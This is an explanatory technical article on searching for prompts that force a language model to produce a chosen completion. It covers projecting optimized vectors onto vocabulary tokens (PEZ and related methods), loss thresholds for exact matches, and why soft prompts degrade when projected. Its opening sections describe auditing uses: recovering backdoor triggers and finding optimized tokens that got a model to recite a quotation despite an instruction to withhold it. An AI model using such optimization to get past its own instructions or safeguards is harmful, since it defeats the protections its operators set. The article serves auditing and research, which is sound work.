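# Projecting Continuous Embeddings onto Vocabulary Tokens to Find Prompts That Force a Completion

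## What does it mean to search for a prompt that forces a completion?

A language model continues a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, appending one piece, and repeating. Usually a person writes the prompt and the model generates the completion. Researchers can also fix a target completion and search for a prompt after which the model produces exactly that text. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this task string elicitation. One of the paper's toy targets is the phrase "over the lazy dog". The prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" elicits it by continuation, and "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" elicits it by repetition.

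Auditors want such prompts because some behaviors are too rare for ordinary testing to bring out. A model that wipes a bank account once in ten million conversations is a serious problem, but a tester typing plausible questions will probably never find the input that triggers it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore treat the audit as a search in which the auditor specifies the output and an algorithm looks for the input. Backdoors, behaviors planted behind a secret trigger phrase, show why the search has to be exact. One test model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) repeats a fixed hostile phrase when the prompt opens with one literal marker string, and behaves normally otherwise. The paper's method found a cluster of strings closely related to the marker,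 but none of them triggered the phrase. Search over real tokens can do better on some planted triggers. In the additional trigger-recovery tests in *CSO-LLM* (2026), the discrete version of the paper's method beat the alternatives by a wide margin, most clearly on a trigger three tokens long.

Copyright and privacy give auditors another reason to search for such prompts. If a short prompt makes a model recite a long passage word for word, the passage must be stored in the model. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures memorization by dividing the length of the passage by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it exactly. Llama-2-7B-chat recited one particular quotation in full when the researchers added two optimized tokens to a plain request for a famous quote. When they put an instruction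 to withhold famous quotes in front, the plain request failed, but a new search found tokens that elicited the quotation again.

Their measure also gives no credit to "repeat after me" prompts, because a prompt that contains the passage is longer than the passage. Jones and colleagues instead forbid the prompt and the target from sharing any token. Some such rule is necessary because a model that follows instructions well will repeat nearly anything, so a search without one may find only prompts that tell the model to repeat the target.

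### Tokens, vectors and two kinds of prompt

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama 2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with its row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses the usual notation for this step, in which a token is a row of zeros with a single 1 in that token's column, and multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives the token's vector. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the vector has 4,096 entries.

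After that lookup, the model's computation depends only on the vectors. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the lookup and feed in any vectors they like, including ones that match no row of the table. A sequence of freely chosen vectors is called a soft prompt, while a sequence of real vocabulary tokens is called a hard prompt. A soft prompt of 15 vectors for that Llama model consists of 61,440 adjustable numbers. Gradient descent can adjust them all at once by repeatedly computing how the loss changes with each number and moving each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A hard prompt of 15 tokens can't be adjusted this way, because each token is chosen from a fixed list with no intermediate values between entries.

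Soft prompts are easier to optimize, but they are nearly useless outside the model that produced them. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the reasons. A commercial API that accepts text cannot take raw vectors. Two models may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, training has arranged the two spaces differently, so the same 4,096 numbers have unrelated meanings in the two models. Wen and colleagues also found that a soft prompt transferred poorly between two models with the same text encoder. They optimized prompts against CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then used them to generate images with Stable Diffusion, which shares CLIP's text encoder. On pictures from the LAION collection, images from an eight-token hard prompt had a similarity score of 0.697 to the originals, compared with 0.408 for images from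 an eight-vector soft prompt.

A person also can't simply read a soft prompt by projecting it onto the vocabulary, which means replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that training from different random starting points produces different soft prompts for the same task, and that their nearest tokens look irrelevant to the task.

A hard prompt has none of these problems, but typing it in can change its tokens. If a search returns the tokens "foot" and "ball" side by side, for example, they become "football" when typed, which the tokenizer may encode as one token. The model then receives a different input from the one the search tested. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) handles this by restricting the search to token sequences that stay the same after being decoded to text and tokenized again.

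A hard prompt can be used on a different model, but it may not have the same effect there. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completed with particular two-token outputs and gave them to a larger model, GPT-3, which produced the same first token for half of them.

Restricting a prompt to real tokens makes it less effective. Baser and colleagues studied models after an edit had overwritten a stored fact, and searched for a prefix that brings the old fact back. Their soft prefix recovered 80.07% of held-out facts, while their prefix of real tokens recovered 49.0%. The two prefixes came from different optimizers and partly different objectives, so the 31-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the tokens. Still, an auditor who needs a prompt to paste into a text box should expect it to work less well than a soft prefix.

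### The target loss and the exact match

To search for a prompt, an algorithm needs a number that tells it how close it is. Exact match is the real goal: the model, always choosing its most probable next token (greedy decoding), reproduces the target completion token for token. As a guide it is hopeless, because it is either true or false and gives no hint about which way to move. The standard substitute is the target loss. For a prompt $x$ and a target $y$ of $n$ tokens it is

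$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $p(y_i \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the model gives the $i$-th target token after the prompt and the earlier target tokens. A loss of zero would mean certainty at every step. In many applications the prompt $x$ includes fixed text as well, and the search controls only a slot inside it.

Undoing the logarithm gives the probability of the entire target, $P(y \mid x) = e^{-L}$. If the model samples its tokens from these probabilities, as many deployed systems roughly do, this is the chance that a single attempt produces the target.

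Papers differ on whether they report the total loss $L$ or the mean per token, $L/n$. Jones and colleagues report the total, while Baser and colleagues report the mean. The same value can imply very different probabilities. For a ten-token target, a total loss of 0.5 means the whole target has probability 0.61, while a mean loss of 0.5 means a total of 5 and a probability of 0.007.

If the total loss $L$ is below $\ln 2$, about 0.693, greedy decoding produces the target exactly. The target's probability, $P(y \mid x) = e^{-L}$, is then above one half. That probability is a product of $n$ factors, one per target token, and no factor exceeds 1, so each factor is at least as large as the product. Every target token therefore has probability above one half given the prompt and the target tokens before it, and no other token can be as likely. Greedy decoding picks the first target token, then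 the second, and so on to the end. Jones and colleagues state that this result is guaranteed once the target has a probability of 0.5.

For a target of $n$ tokens, the per-token threshold is $\ln 2 / n$, which is about 0.07 for ten tokens, 0.035 for twenty and 0.007 for a hundred.

A prompt can miss these figures by a wide margin and still work. Jones and colleagues found that exact matches were frequent at probabilities much lower than one half. The argument above shows why, since it needs only that each token has probability above one half, or equivalently that each token's own loss is below $\ln 2$. Ten tokens at 0.6 each satisfy this with a total loss of about 5. Greedy decoding requires even less, since it picks a token with probability 0.4 whenever the closest rival has 0.3. Some invented ten-token cases illustrate this.

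| Probabilities of the ten target tokens | Total loss | Mean loss | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 each | 0.51 | 0.051 | Yes, by the ln 2 threshold |
| Nine at 0.99; one at 0.45, with a rival token at 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.089 | No |
| 0.6 each | 5.11 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 0.4 each, with the closest rival at 0.3 | 9.16 | 0.92 | Yes |

The prompt in the second row fails even though its loss is a tenth of that of the prompt in the last row. One weak position is enough to prevent an exact match, and averaging the loss over ten positions hides it. Once greedy decoding picks a wrong token, the rest of the output may also be wrong, because the 0.99 probabilities after the weak position assume the right token there. A falling mean loss is therefore a good sign during a search, but while it is above the threshold, the only way to find out whether the prompt works is to run the model and compare its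 output with the target.

### How large the search is

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{15}$, or about $3.8 \times 10^{67}$, different 15-token prompts. A machine that tested a billion prompts per second would need about $10^{51}$ years to test them all. Changing a single token of an existing prompt leaves only $15 \times 31{,}999$, or about 480,000, possibilities. An algorithm could measure all of those, but this would take a lot of computation and would have to be repeated after every change.

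There may be no prompt that forces a given completion. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so each prompt has exactly one 16-token completion. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are 32,000 times as many 16-token sequences as 15-token prompts, so 15-token prompts can force at most one in 32,000 of those sequences. For 20-token sequences, the limit is roughly one in $3 \times 10^{22}$. Most of these sequences are gibberish, and ordinary sentences can presumably be forced much more often than the average sequence. But when a target consists of random tokens and is longer than the prompt, an optimizer may fail because no prompt forces that target.

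The results are quite different for very short targets. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrow the idea of a reachable set from control theory, using it to mean the outputs that some prompt can make a given model produce. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, would make its true next token the model's top choice. They succeeded more than 97% of the time on three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one. However, their targets were only one token long, and each additional target token adds another position where the model might prefer a different token.

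There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so every practical method uses the loss, and usually its gradient, to guide the search. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework that collects more than fifteen such optimizers, sorts the gradient-based ones by what they change. Some optimize continuous vectors and project them onto real tokens, either during the run or at the end, as PEZ (Wen and colleagues) does. Others keep real tokens throughout, swapping one or a few at a time and using the measured loss to decide which swaps to keep. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the 2023 method that most later work uses as its baseline, works this way.

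## How does PEZ work, step by step?

PEZ keeps two versions of the prompt. The soft prompt is a set of stored continuous vectors, and the hard prompt is the result of projecting those vectors onto the vocabulary. At every step, PEZ runs the model only on the hard prompt and uses gradient descent to make a small update to only the soft prompt. Wen and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1 of their paper.

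### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a model with fixed weights, the model's embedding matrix $E$, a loss $L$ to minimize, a number of steps $T$, and a learning rate $\eta$, which scales each update to the prompt. $P$ is the stored prompt, a list of $M$ vectors, and $\mathrm{Proj}_E(P)$ is its projection onto the rows of $E$.

1. Pick $M$ tokens and store their embeddings as $P$.
2. Project the stored vectors: $P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P)$.
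3. Run the model on $P'$, measure the loss, and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $P'$.
4. Apply that gradient to the stored vectors: $P \leftarrow P - \eta g$.
5. Return to the projection, until the loop has run $T$ times.
6. Project $P$ once more and output the resulting tokens.

The starting vectors are embeddings of real tokens, so the first projection doesn't change them. The first update then moves the stored vectors away from the token embeddings, and from that point $P$ and $P'$ usually differ.

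PEZ can use any loss that has a gradient. Wen and colleagues searched for captions that describe an image, using one minus the CLIP similarity between caption and image as the loss. They also searched for prompts that make a language model classify text correctly. To force a completion, the same loop can use the target loss. A forward pass runs the projected prompt, followed by the target tokens, through the model, and a backward pass gives the gradient at each prompt vector.

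For image prompts, Wen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, and their main comparison used eight-token prompts. They replaced the plain update in the fourth step with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that scales each number's step by the recent size of its gradients. For the classification tasks, they optimized ten-token prompts on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using the related optimizer Adafactor and batches of 32 examples. They tried learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for these tasks and reported the best. For prompts meant to transfer to larger models, they ran 5,000 steps.

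The projection adds little computation to a PEZ step, so each step takes about as much as one forward and one backward pass. Comparing 15 vectors of 4,096 entries with 32,000 vocabulary rows takes about two billion multiplications. Running a model with seven billion parameters takes roughly seven billion multiplications per token, and computing the gradient takes more.

### Two methods that project after the update

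Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with two earlier methods that also combine gradients and projection. Both come from Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*. With $\nabla L(P)$ for the gradient of the loss at $P$, the three updates are:

$$\text{AutoPrompt-SGD:}\quad P_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_E\big[P_i - \eta\,\nabla L(P_i)\big]$$

$$\text{FluentPrompt:}\quad P_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_E\big[P_i - \eta\,\nabla L(P_i) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta_i}\;z\big]$$

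$$\text{PEZ:}\quad P_{i+1} = P_i - \eta\,\nabla L\big(\mathrm{Proj}_E[P_i]\big)$$

AutoPrompt-SGD takes a gradient step, projects the result and keeps only the projection, so it loses any movement that doesn't reach a new token. PEZ computes the gradient at the projected tokens but applies it to the unprojected vector, which it keeps for the next step. If both methods start from the same tokens, their first gradients are the same, so they can differ only from the second step on.

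The name AutoPrompt-SGD is a little misleading. The original AutoPrompt, from 2020, uses the gradient to pick candidate replacement tokens and then runs the model on each to find the best. Shi and colleagues replaced that with projected gradient descent, which doesn't test candidates. Wen and colleagues adopted the simplified version partly to avoid the extra runs. On a sentiment task, the simplified version beat a cut-down AutoPrompt that considers only one candidate, so the result is only weak evidence about the full original.

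FluentPrompt adds random noise to each step. In the formula, $z$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, and $\beta_i$ shrinks from 1.0 to 0.0001 over the run. Shi and colleagues wanted to study many different readable prompts, and the noise made the prompts more varied. They also added a fluency term to the loss, which penalizes prompts to which the model assigns low probability. Wen and colleagues used the same term in their text experiments, also with a weight of 0.003.

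### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the embedding has one dimension, with token A at 0 and token B at 1. The learning rate is 1. The gradient of the loss is $-0.3$ at A and $+0.3$ at B, so a small step from either token toward the other lowers the loss.

AutoPrompt-SGD starts at A and steps to $0 - (-0.3) = 0.3$. The nearest token is still A, so projection returns the prompt to 0. Every later step repeats this, so the prompt never reaches B even though each step moves toward it.

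PEZ keeps the 0.3.

| Step | Stored value | Token the model runs on | Gradient there | New stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | B | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | A | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | B | +0.3 | 0.3 |

After two steps the stored value is past the midpoint, so the prompt switches to B. At B the gradient points back and the stored value returns to 0.3, so the prompt alternates between A and B until the run ends.

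Algorithm 1 never compares the two losses, so its output depends on when the run stops. It returns B after an even number of steps, when the stored value is 0.6, and A after an odd number. After 3,000 steps it returns B, although the last prompt it measured was A, because the final projection comes after the last update. The two gradients show that the loss has a low point somewhere between 0 and 1, where there is no token, but they don't show which token is better.

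FluentPrompt's noise can also move the prompt out of A. At a learning rate of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 at the start of a run. A point at 0.3 must move more than 0.2 to land nearer B, and the noise moves it that far with probability 0.44. By the end of the run, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.014, so the same move would be a fourteen-sigma event. The noise is no more likely to move the prompt from A to B than from B to A, so in this example the prompt switches between tokens early on and then stays on whichever one it last reached.

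The same arithmetic gives a general condition. With ordinary straight-line distance, a step from token $a$ ends up closer to token $b$ than to $a$ only if

$$-\eta\, g \cdot (b-a) > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert b-a\rVert^2.$$

In the example this means $0.3\,\eta > 0.5$, so AutoPrompt-SGD needs a learning rate above 1.67 to leave A. At a rate of 2 it does leave, and then alternates as PEZ does. The same inequality applies to PEZ, but with the sum of all the gradients so far in place of the single gradient $g$. A low learning rate therefore only delays the switch. At a rate of 0.01, PEZ would reach B after 167 steps.

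Wen and colleagues found much the same with real embeddings. On image prompts, they varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 100. PEZ performed reliably across that range, while at the lowest rates AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt did about as well as a random prompt. In the classification tasks, the two older methods used rates of 1, 3 and 10, at least ten times the corresponding rates for PEZ.

### Where the idea comes from

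The trick of keeping a continuous copy is older than PEZ. Researchers who wanted neural networks to run on phones and other small devices had tried restricting each weight to two values, $-1$ and $+1$, so that the arithmetic takes much less computation. Training such a network raises the same problem as searching for a hard prompt, because gradient descent makes small changes to values that can only change in large steps.

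The obvious approach is to take a gradient step and round each weight back to the nearest allowed value. Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, write this as $w \leftarrow Q(w - \alpha \nabla f(w))$, where $Q$ is the rounding and $\alpha$ the learning rate. They point out that when the steps are much smaller than the spacing between allowed values, the weights may never leave their starting points. A 2015 method called BinaryConnect instead stores full-precision weights $w_r$ and rounds them only to compute the gradient:

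$$w_r \leftarrow w_r - \alpha \nabla f(Q(w_r)).$$

PEZ uses the same method, but with projection onto the vocabulary instead of rounding, and prompt vectors instead of weights. Wen and colleagues credit the earlier work, and Tom Goldstein is an author of both papers.

Li and colleagues also tested how much the stored copy matters. They trained a network with binary weights in its convolutional layers to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark. With BinaryConnect, the test error was 8.21%, close to the 7.12% of the same network at full precision. With rounding after every step, the error was 21.88% and the binary weights did not change at all during training, so the network presumably learned only in the layers left at full precision. The gap between BinaryConnect and full precision was larger on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, where the errors were 52.11% and 36.04%.

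Wen and colleagues call re-projecting after each gradient step "stochastic rounding", but Li and colleagues use that term for a random method, which rounds 0.3 up to 1 with probability 0.3 and down to 0 with probability 0.7. AutoPrompt-SGD always takes the nearest token, so it corresponds to deterministic rounding. The distinction matters because the two fail differently. Stochastic rounding does keep moving, but lowering the learning rate makes its moves rarer without making them better. Li and colleagues showed this on a one-variable problem with several dips, running each method for a million iterations. As they lowered the learning rate from 1 to 0.001, BinaryConnect's rounded values gathered at the lowest dip, while those of stochastic rounding remained spread out.

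The theory behind BinaryConnect is weak, and weaker still for prompts. Li and colleagues prove that, for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no separate dips to get stuck in), the method comes within some error of the minimum, and that this error grows with the spacing between allowed values. Their guarantee covers only the stored weights, not the rounded ones. If a stored weight settles near 0, halfway between $-1$ and $+1$, a tiny update can flip the rounded weight, which may keep flipping forever, as in the earlier alternation between A and B.

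A language model's loss is not a convex function of its prompt, and the distances between token embeddings are fixed. A large network can probably tolerate some weights that never settle, but in a prompt of eight tokens, one unsettled token is an eighth of the prompt.

### Details in the released code

Algorithm 1 leaves some choices open. The group released its code on Hugging Face, and a copy there, *pez-dispenser* (2023), shows what they chose.

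To find the nearest token, FluentPrompt uses straight-line distance, while the PEZ code uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The two measures can give different tokens. For example, with a stored vector of $(1.2, 1.0)$ and tokens at $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$, FluentPrompt would pick the first token, which is at a distance of 1.02 against 2.69 for the second. The PEZ code would pick the second, which has a cosine similarity of 0.996 against 0.77 for the first.

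Cosine similarity may also explain why PEZ tolerates very high learning rates. Once the accumulated gradients are much larger than the starting vector, raising the learning rate makes the stored vector longer but barely changes its direction, so the nearest token stays the same.

The code also uses AdamW where Algorithm 1 has a plain gradient step, and this changes the A/B example. AdamW's steps are about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. It also averages over recent gradients, so a vector keeps moving for a while after the gradient reverses. With a learning rate of 0.1 and AdamW's default averaging, the stored value reaches 0.6 after six steps and continues to about 0.71 before turning back. The model runs on B for ten steps in a row before the prompt falls back to A, so the prompt still alternates, but more slowly.

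The most useful addition is a record of the best prompt. At every step, the code scores the current hard prompt against all the target images and saves its text if the score is the highest so far. At the end, it returns the saved text instead of the final projection. In the A/B example, it would return whichever token has the lower loss. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* does the same in its tests of PEZ, which run for 3,000 steps and keep the prompt with the highest CLIP similarity. The record doesn't affect the search, so PEZ will move away from its best prompt as readily as from any other, and may not return to it.

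The code doesn't check that the text it returns tokenizes back to the same tokens, so anyone who adapts it to force an exact completion should add that check.

### Where the cost of real tokens goes

Every loss that PEZ computes is the loss of a hard prompt, because the model never receives the stored vectors. An auditor who saves the best prompt and feeds the same tokens to the model will get the same loss as in the search. This avoids the gap between the optimized loss and the final prompt's loss that appears when someone optimizes a soft prompt to a very low loss and projects it once at the end. PEZ never measures the loss of the stored vectors themselves, and the result does not depend on it.

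The restriction to real tokens still has a cost, and in PEZ the cost moves into the gradient. The gradient describes how the loss changes close to the projected prompt $P'$. The algorithm applies it to $P$, which is somewhere else. And the hard prompt changes only when a stored vector gets all the way to another token's territory, so a gradient that is accurate for tiny moves has to serve as a forecast for a large one. For a switch from token $a$ to token $b$ the forecast is

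$$L(b) \approx L(a) + g\cdot(b-a).$$

In the example, the gradient at A predicts that B's loss is 0.3 lower than A's, and the gradient at B predicts the opposite, that A's loss is 0.3 lower. At least one of these predictions must be wrong, but PEZ acts on each in turn.

Longer prompts cause further errors. PEZ updates every position in the same step but computes each position's gradient as if the other tokens stayed fixed, so the gradients don't capture the combined effect of several tokens switching at once. Each position's stored vector also contains a sum of old gradients, some computed when the neighboring tokens were different. These continue to affect the vector long after the prompt has changed, until newer gradients outweigh them.

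Wen and colleagues see the accumulation as a strength because it makes the search less sensitive to the learning rate and to noise in the data. Noise arises when each step uses a different batch of examples, and the sum averages out their differences. A search for one fixed completion has no such noise because it computes the same loss function at every step. Once the starting tokens are fixed, nothing in the run is random, so a run that enters a cycle like the one between A and B will stay in it. More steps won't help, but a different start might. Wen and colleagues optimized their image prompts from five random starts and kept the prompt with the lowest loss, which gave a better result than a single run.

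## Why does the loss rise when an optimized vector is replaced by its nearest token?

The loss usually rises when a method, unlike PEZ, optimizes a soft prompt freely and projects it only once, at the end. This increase, known as the discretization gap, is often large because a small move away from an optimized vector can raise the loss steeply, and the nearest token is often not close.

### The loss around a soft optimum

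Let $s$ be the soft prompt on which gradient descent has settled, written as one long list of numbers, and let $\delta$ be the move from $s$ to the projected prompt. For a small move, a Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

$$L(s+\delta) \approx L(s) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $s$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At an optimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise another step would lower the loss, so the middle term vanishes and the gap is roughly $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Along a single direction with curvature $h$, a move of length $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h d^2$.

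Suppose the loss around the optimized vector has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. One token lies 0.3 away in the steep direction, and a second lies 1.0 away in the flat direction. Moving to the first raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \cdot 100 \cdot 0.3^2 = 4.5$, while moving to the second raises it by $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 \cdot 1.0^2 = 0.5$. Projection picks the first token because it is nearer. If the soft prompt had a total loss close to zero, the target completion now has a probability of about 1%. With the second token, it would have been about 61%, which is enough to guarantee an exact match under greedy decoding. The first token would have to lie within 0.1 of the optimum to do as well as the second.

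The approximation holds only for small moves. If the nearest token were 2.0 away in the steep direction, the formula would give a loss increase of 200. A model that guessed uniformly among 32,000 tokens would have a total loss of only 104 on a ten-token target, so the real loss must flatten out before then. The formula can also overestimate the loss at a distant token, because there may be another dip there that the derivatives at $s$ don't reveal.

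Projection seems to move an optimized embedding a long way. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the distance from an optimized embedding to its projected tokens is often larger than the perturbation the embedding can tolerate. Along a line of interpolated embeddings, the loss was low and fairly stable near both ends, so small perturbations there did little harm. Projecting each point to its nearest tokens raised the loss sharply, and it stayed high along the whole line, including at the two ends.

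*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes a similar failure in image models. Optimized embeddings could make a model's output collapse onto one result, but the effect dropped significantly after the embeddings were projected onto tokens. The paper attributes this to the embeddings sitting in very narrow basins, so that replacing them with real tokens moves them out. That can't be the full explanation, because PEZ and GCG failed on the same task, and both measure the loss on real tokens throughout. Either no token sequence falls into such a basin, or neither search found one.

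### Errors at several positions

A prompt has many positions, and projection moves all of them at once. The expansion then has a term for each position and a cross term for each pair:

$$\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Suppose a prompt has two positions with one number each, and the loss has a curvature of 10 at both and a cross term of 9. Moving either position by 0.3 alone raises the loss by 0.45. Moving both by $+0.3$ raises it by $0.45 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.71$. Moving one by $+0.3$ and the other by $-0.3$ raises it by only $0.45 + 0.45 - 0.81 = 0.09$, because the second error nearly cancels the first.

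Projection selects the nearest token at each position separately, so it does not select tokens so that their errors cancel. In a 15-token prompt, errors could cancel between any of 105 pairs of positions. If each position had just two plausible tokens, there would be 32,768 possible prompts, and projection would produce only one of them.

Small errors add up even without cross terms. If each of fifteen replacements adds 0.45 to the loss, the total reaches 6.75 and the target's probability falls to about 0.1%.

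*Distribution Prompting* (2025) searches for prompts after which a model's next-token probabilities match a chosen distribution. On Llama3.2-1B, soft prompts generally came closer than hard ones, and prompts that mixed soft positions with real tokens matched less closely as the number of real tokens rose. The soft prompts had almost no loss on the most concentrated distributions, which are most like forcing a particular token. The optimizer accounted for the real tokens in the mixed prompts during the run, so the experiment measures the loss from restricting positions to real tokens, not the larger loss from projecting at the end.

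### Working prompts next to any text

*Prompt Waywardness* gives a more basic reason to distrust projection. It hypothesizes that for any task, any model and any text of a given length, some soft prompt projects exactly onto that text and yet does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of that length, even if the text is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it. Formally, the losses of the two soft prompts on test data differ by less than a small amount $\Delta$. The hypothesis doesn't specify $\Delta$, so it has to be estimated experimentally.

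The theoretical argument has two steps. First, projection maps a region of the embedding space to each token. If a token's nearest neighbor is a distance $d'$ away, all of the infinitely many vectors within $d'/2$ of the token's embedding project onto that token. The paper proves this for any distance metric. Second, a soft prompt enters the model before the first layer, so every layer can amplify small differences between vectors. Even a narrow region should therefore contain vectors with very different effects.

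The first step is a proof, but the second needs evidence, because the infinitely many vectors in a region could all behave like the token at its center.

The researchers tested it on GPT-2 Large with five text classification tasks. They collected 62 texts unrelated to these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large text corpus. For each text they trained a soft prompt to minimize

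$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - p_{\text{text}}\rVert^2}{L},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the task, $p_{\text{text}}$ holds the embeddings of the chosen text, $L$ is the prompt's length in tokens, and $\gamma = 0.01$ sets how strongly the second term pulls the prompt toward the text. For comparison they trained a prompt of the same length with $\gamma = 0$. Both started from the embeddings of the chosen text and ran for 2,000 steps. The table gives averages over all 62 texts and three random seeds.

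| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Word overlap (F1) between the projection and the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two sentiment classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five sentiment classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question calls for | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

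An overlap of 94% or more usually means a single word differs. One soft prompt projected exactly onto a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range, and that soft prompt sorted movie reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy.

If the projected text described what a prompt does, anchoring the prompt to a text that states the task should have reduced accuracy less than anchoring it to an irrelevant text. The researchers wrote true definitions of the five tasks and repeated the training with them. The average relative drop in accuracy was 1.6%, compared with about 1.4% for the irrelevant texts.

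Very short prompts were an exception. The overlap was below 60% with four tokens and close to complete from about 14 tokens on. The effect was stronger in larger models. On the two-class movie reviews, the accuracy drop shrank from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion. GPT-2 models are small and old by current standards, but this trend gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger ones.

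The result helps explain why the loss rises. Suppose one soft prompt classifies news topics, another classifies sentiment, and both project onto the same line of code. That line can't preserve what made the two prompts different, so at least one of them will almost certainly lose most of its accuracy when projected. Shi and colleagues cite the work for the finding that mapping an effective soft prompt to its nearest tokens makes it perform much worse.

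Because each search started at the chosen text and stayed near it by design, the experiment shows that good soft prompts exist near that text, but not how often an ordinary optimization ends next to an irrelevant text.

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, found the same pattern in models that generate, detect and classify images. They trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts, starting from various words. Solutions close to unrelated words worked about as well as those close to related ones. In one case the embedding's nearest word was "cat", but Stable Diffusion drew a vase. For an embedding so close to "cat" to produce a vase, the loss near it must change a great deal over a short distance, much as it does along the steep direction in the example with curvature 100.

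The paper concludes that a soft prompt's projection can mislead readers about what the vectors do. For example, a company could publish the projection of a résumé-ranking prompt as proof that the prompt is fair, while the vectors discriminate against a minority group. Searches that reward a soft prompt for working and its projection for being readable have the same problem, because they can find a working prompt with a readable projection unrelated to what its vectors do.

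### How far optimized vectors are from real tokens

During training, a language model's first layer receives only rows of the embedding matrix, sometimes with position information added. Training doesn't specify how the model should treat vectors between these rows, but gradient descent on a soft prompt can produce them.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warn that comparing the two directly may mislead. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) found that the starting distribution strongly affects where tuned embeddings end up, and that models can work with vectors from completely new regions. An optimizer that starts at real tokens may stop close to them, which explains some of the differences between studies.

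The nearest token can also be far from the optimized vector. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports that in each of six models, 84% to 100% of the soft-prompt vectors were still nearest to their starting token. Yet in five of the six, the median cosine similarity to that token had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34, an angle of 70 to 76 degrees. If such a vector has the same length as the token's embedding, the distance between them is 1.15 to 1.22 times that length, so the vector is closer to the origin than to the token.

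A vector can move this far and keep its nearest token because almost everything in a high-dimensional space is far from everything else. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, and the best match among 32,000 random directions reaches only about 0.065. A token with a similarity of 0.25 would easily be the nearest. Real embeddings aren't randomly arranged, so their similarities run higher, but a token can still be clearly the nearest to a vector and a poor substitute for it.

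Sometimes no token is clearly the nearest. The web article *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* lists the top matches for a soft prompt trained to make a model concise. They are "London" and three unrelated words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a similarity of about 0.09, which is not much better than chance.

*EmbedGrad* (2025) presents a case at the opposite extreme. The method starts from a written prompt and adjusts its embeddings by gradient descent. Afterwards the prompt worked better, but every embedding still matched its original token with a score above 0.95 out of 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the prompt kept its meaning. That may be right, but projection would return the original prompt and lose the entire improvement.

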